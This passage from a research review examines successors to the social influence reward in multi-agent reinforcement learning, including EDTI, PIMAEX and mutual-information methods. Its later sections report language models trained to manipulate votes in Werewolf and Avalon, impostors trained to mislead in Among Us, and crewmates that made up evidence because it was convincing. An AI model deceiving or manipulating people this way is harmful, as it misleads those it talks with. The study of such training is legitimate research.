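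These tests may not have been fair to the original reward. Wang and colleagues list the weights for their own reward terms but not for the influence reward, whose best weight had varied a good deal between Cleanup and Harvest. EDTI also lacks one of the original's main attractions, because during training it needs the partner's states, actions, rewards and value estimates. Jaques and colleagues had objected to inequity aversion because it needed other agents' rewards.

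### Being paid by the agents one influences

In *PIMAEX*, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) at LMU Munich turned the payment round. Agents send each other symbols, as in the second of the original experiments, and each recipient in effect rewards the sender for influencing it towards something new or profitable. Agent j earns

rⱼ = Σₖ [ α · PIⱼₖ + β · PIⱼₖ · rₖ + γ · VIⱼₖ ]

where the sum covers every recipient k. Policy influence, PI, measures how far j's symbol shifts k's action probabilities. Value influence, VI, is the amount by which the symbol raises k's estimate of its own future reward. The reward rₖ combines what k earns from the game with what it earns from curiosity. The three Greek letters are weights, so γ is not the discount here.

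The α term is essentially the original influence reward, the γ term is similar to EDTI, and the β term is new. If a symbol has an influence of 0.3 nats, the β term gives the sender a reward of 0.3β when the recipient earns 1 and nothing when it earns 0. The recipient loses no reward when the sender gets this one, unlike Dong and colleagues' agents in Cleanup, which lost reward when they rewarded each other.

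The β term rewards the sender whenever influence and reward coincide, even if the influence did not cause the reward. For example, if a symbol makes the recipient switch between two actions that would each have earned a reward of 1, the β term still rewards the sender. The γ term avoids this problem if the recipient's estimates are accurate, because the symbol did not increase the reward the recipient could expect.

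The α term also differs slightly from the original. Kölle and colleagues compare the recipient's response to the actual symbol with its average response to all the other symbols, weighted equally. Equal weighting removes the extra reward for rare acts and the link to mutual information.

They tested each term separately, always together with curiosity, in a game called Consume/Explore. Each of four agents owns a production line that delivers one item every ten steps. An agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, explore, or do nothing. After 2,000 successful explore actions by the group, every line delivers one more item per cycle, up to five. Exploring is certain to succeed only if at least two agents do it on the same step.

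Plain PPO agents got worse during training. Curious agents did better, and agents with any of the three influence terms earned more in total than those with curiosity alone. The β version earned the most and varied least between episodes. So the original form of influence helped in this game, but less than influence multiplied by the recipient's reward.

The gains in exploration were much smaller. Agents with an influence term explored in pairs for about a third of each episode, and agents with only curiosity did so for almost as long. No method got three agents to explore together. The β agents earned more than the α agents, but the α agents explored the most, so a stake in the others' curiosity did not make agents explore more. Two of the four β agents did most of the exploring, while the other two mainly consumed.

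Each result averages only three seeds, after 10 million training steps. The comparison also lacks agents with a message channel but no influence reward, which Jaques and colleagues included, so some of the gain could come from the channel.

Kölle and colleagues describe Consume/Explore as a sequential social dilemma. If it is one, theirs is the only one of these successors tested in such a game. With their settings, however, the conflict between the individual and the group looks weak. An agent that receives one item every ten steps needs only one of those steps to consume it. It can explore on the other nine, and failed exploration carries no penalty. Even at the highest level of production, half its steps are free. The main difficulty is learning that exploration brings rewards much later. In Cleanup, by contrast, an agent has to leave the apples to clean the river.

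### Rewarding situations or successful episodes

Some methods reward an agent for reaching a position from which it could affect others, whatever it then does. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that is close to another and in its path. The robot in the way has a strong influence on the other whichever action it picks, while a distant robot outside that path has less. Agent i's influence reward is

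Σⱼ I(sⱼ′ ; aᵢ | sᵢ)

which is the mutual information between its action and each other agent's next state, given its own current state. The calculation treats the agent as if it chose its actions uniformly at random.

This removes an oddity of the original reward, which was zero for an influencer that always did the same thing. In the earlier example, the influencee goes up with probability 0.9 if the influencer moves and 0.2 if it stays. Under the new rule, the influencer receives 0.275 nats whichever action it takes and however often it takes it. But for the same reason, the reward for standing at a door does not depend on whether the agent opens or shuts it. The rule encourages agents to go to the door, and only the game's reward encourages them to open or shut it. That is sensible for a team with a shared reward, but much less so for agents with an incentive to exploit each other.

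Du and colleagues compared their method with the original influence reward in eight cooperative settings: chasing prey with three, four or five predators, spreading out over landmarks with three, four or five robots, and forming a line with three or five agents. Their method scored higher than the original in all eight, though its lead over the other methods was small with four predators. They published only learning curves and do not state how many training runs each curve averages.

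One of their control experiments supports using uniformly random actions. When they instead drew the actions from records of past play, the method did much worse with five predators. Those records mix actions from many older versions of the policy, so they are a poor guide to what the agent's actions cause.

Li and colleagues, whose rescue game showed how agents can coordinate on the wrong target, chose to reward coordination only when it goes with success. Each agent earns an additional reward of

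α · I⁺(s; u) − β · I⁻(s; u)

where s is the state of the whole game and u is the combination of all the agents' actions. One network estimates the mutual information I⁺ from a store of better episodes, and another estimates I⁻ from a store of worse ones. An episode counts as better if its total reward beats both the recent average and the worst episode already in the better store. The standard therefore rises as the agents improve.

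The sorting matters because the measure strengthens whatever pattern is in its training episodes, good or bad. In an experiment with the rescue game, Li and colleagues first trained the first network only on episodes in which both agents rescued target C, worth 5, and new agents guided by it learned to rescue C. When the training episodes featured target A instead, worth 11, the agents quickly learned to rescue A.

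In a chase game with 24 predators, only Li and colleagues' method and a rival called VM3-AC learned to cooperate, and VM3-AC took about three times as long. VM3-AC maximises the mutual information between agents' actions, so it is closely related to the original influence reward, which Li and colleagues did not test. Their own measure is hardly about influence any more, because two agents that ignored each other would still score highly if each responded reliably to the state of the game.

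### Moving beliefs towards the truth

Researchers who train language models can measure what a listener believes without waiting for it to act. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward based on this, in a text version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to find out which of the other players is an impostor who is killing them. Between messages, the program reads off the probability that each crewmate would vote for each player. The speaker earns

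B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If a message raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.40 for two crewmates and leaves the rest unchanged, the speaker earns 0.30. A message that lowers it by the same amounts costs the speaker 0.30. The original influence reward would be positive in both cases.

Crewmates trained with this speaking reward and extra practice in listening won about twice as often as those trained only on the game's own reward, though the speaking reward contributed relatively little to that gain. The Stanford researchers also trained impostors on the same reward with its sign reversed. After several rounds in which each side adapted to the other, crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games.

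The reward depends on whether listeners reach the right conclusion, not on whether the speaker's statements are true. Crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the real impostor because it was convincing. The trainer also has to know the right conclusion, which is easy in a game with a hidden role and much harder in most discussions.

Language models can also learn to influence other players to vote for the wrong person. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows the werewolf's identity and tries to protect it. The minion picked an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player. Over training, its success rate rose for all five models, with gains ranging from 2.1% for Qwen3-4B to 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B.

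Another of their tasks, set in the game Avalon, resembles the original comparison of behaviour with and without an influencer's act. The other players voted on a proposed team before and after seeing the trained model's message. The reward depended on the final result and on how far votes had moved in a direction set for the model. The rate at which the group voted as intended rose by between 10.6% and 21.3%.

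Zhang and colleagues also tested whether influence helps a team that may be wrong about who its enemies are. In Werewolf, they prompted the good side's models, without training them, to infer the hidden roles, plan how to influence others, or do both. The table shows how often the good side won.

| Model | Neither | Infer roles | Plan influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
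| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Qwen3-4B did much worse when it planned influence without first working out the roles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion can spread a mistaken suspicion. The other four models did better with influence planning alone than with neither step, by 2 to 9 percentage points, and every model did best with both.

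When Zhang and colleagues then trained models on a combined reward for reading roles correctly and influencing votes, the good side's win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The contribution of the influence reward is hard to judge. The same trained model controlled every player on the good side, so allies' agreement with a speaker could count as influence even if the message persuaded nobody.

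The Stanford researchers had run into a related problem when they trained all the crewmates together. The crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. Neither team compared its reward with the original influence reward.

### What the changes imply about the original reward

Most of these methods add a measure of value or truth to the change in behaviour, since the size of an effect on another agent is a poor guide to whether it is worth having. EDTI and the β and γ terms of *PIMAEX* use the other agent's reward, Li and colleagues use the team's success, and the *Among Us* reward uses the right answer. EITI and the situation-based reward add no such measure, but their agents share the game's reward, so each has a reason to use its influence well.

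Weighting influence by value or truth makes the reward harder to compute outside a simulation. An agent can estimate the original reward by watching what others do. To weight its influence by value, it would also need to know or guess what they gain, and weighting by truth would require someone who knows what is true.

In the three comparisons between the original reward and a successor, the successor generally did better. The successor's own developers ran each comparison and chose the tasks, so the results probably overstate the difference. They still count against the idea that rewarding influence alone is a good general way to teach coordination.

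Results from fully cooperative tasks are much weaker evidence about Cleanup and Harvest, which are social dilemmas. An agent in a fully cooperative game helps itself by helping its partner, so the difficulty is discovering how, whereas an agent in a social dilemma may know exactly how to help and still earn more by not helping. A method can solve the discovery problem without addressing the incentive problem, so success in cooperative tasks does not confirm the original claim about social dilemmas, nor does failure refute it.

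We also can't assume that the later methods would do better in Cleanup. A reward like EDTI would give each agent a stake in what the others earn, much as the group reward did in the original experiments. The agents trained with that group reward earned more in total but divided it very unequally. A fair test of EDTI in Cleanup would therefore have to compare it with agents that simply share each other's rewards, to check whether measuring influence adds anything.
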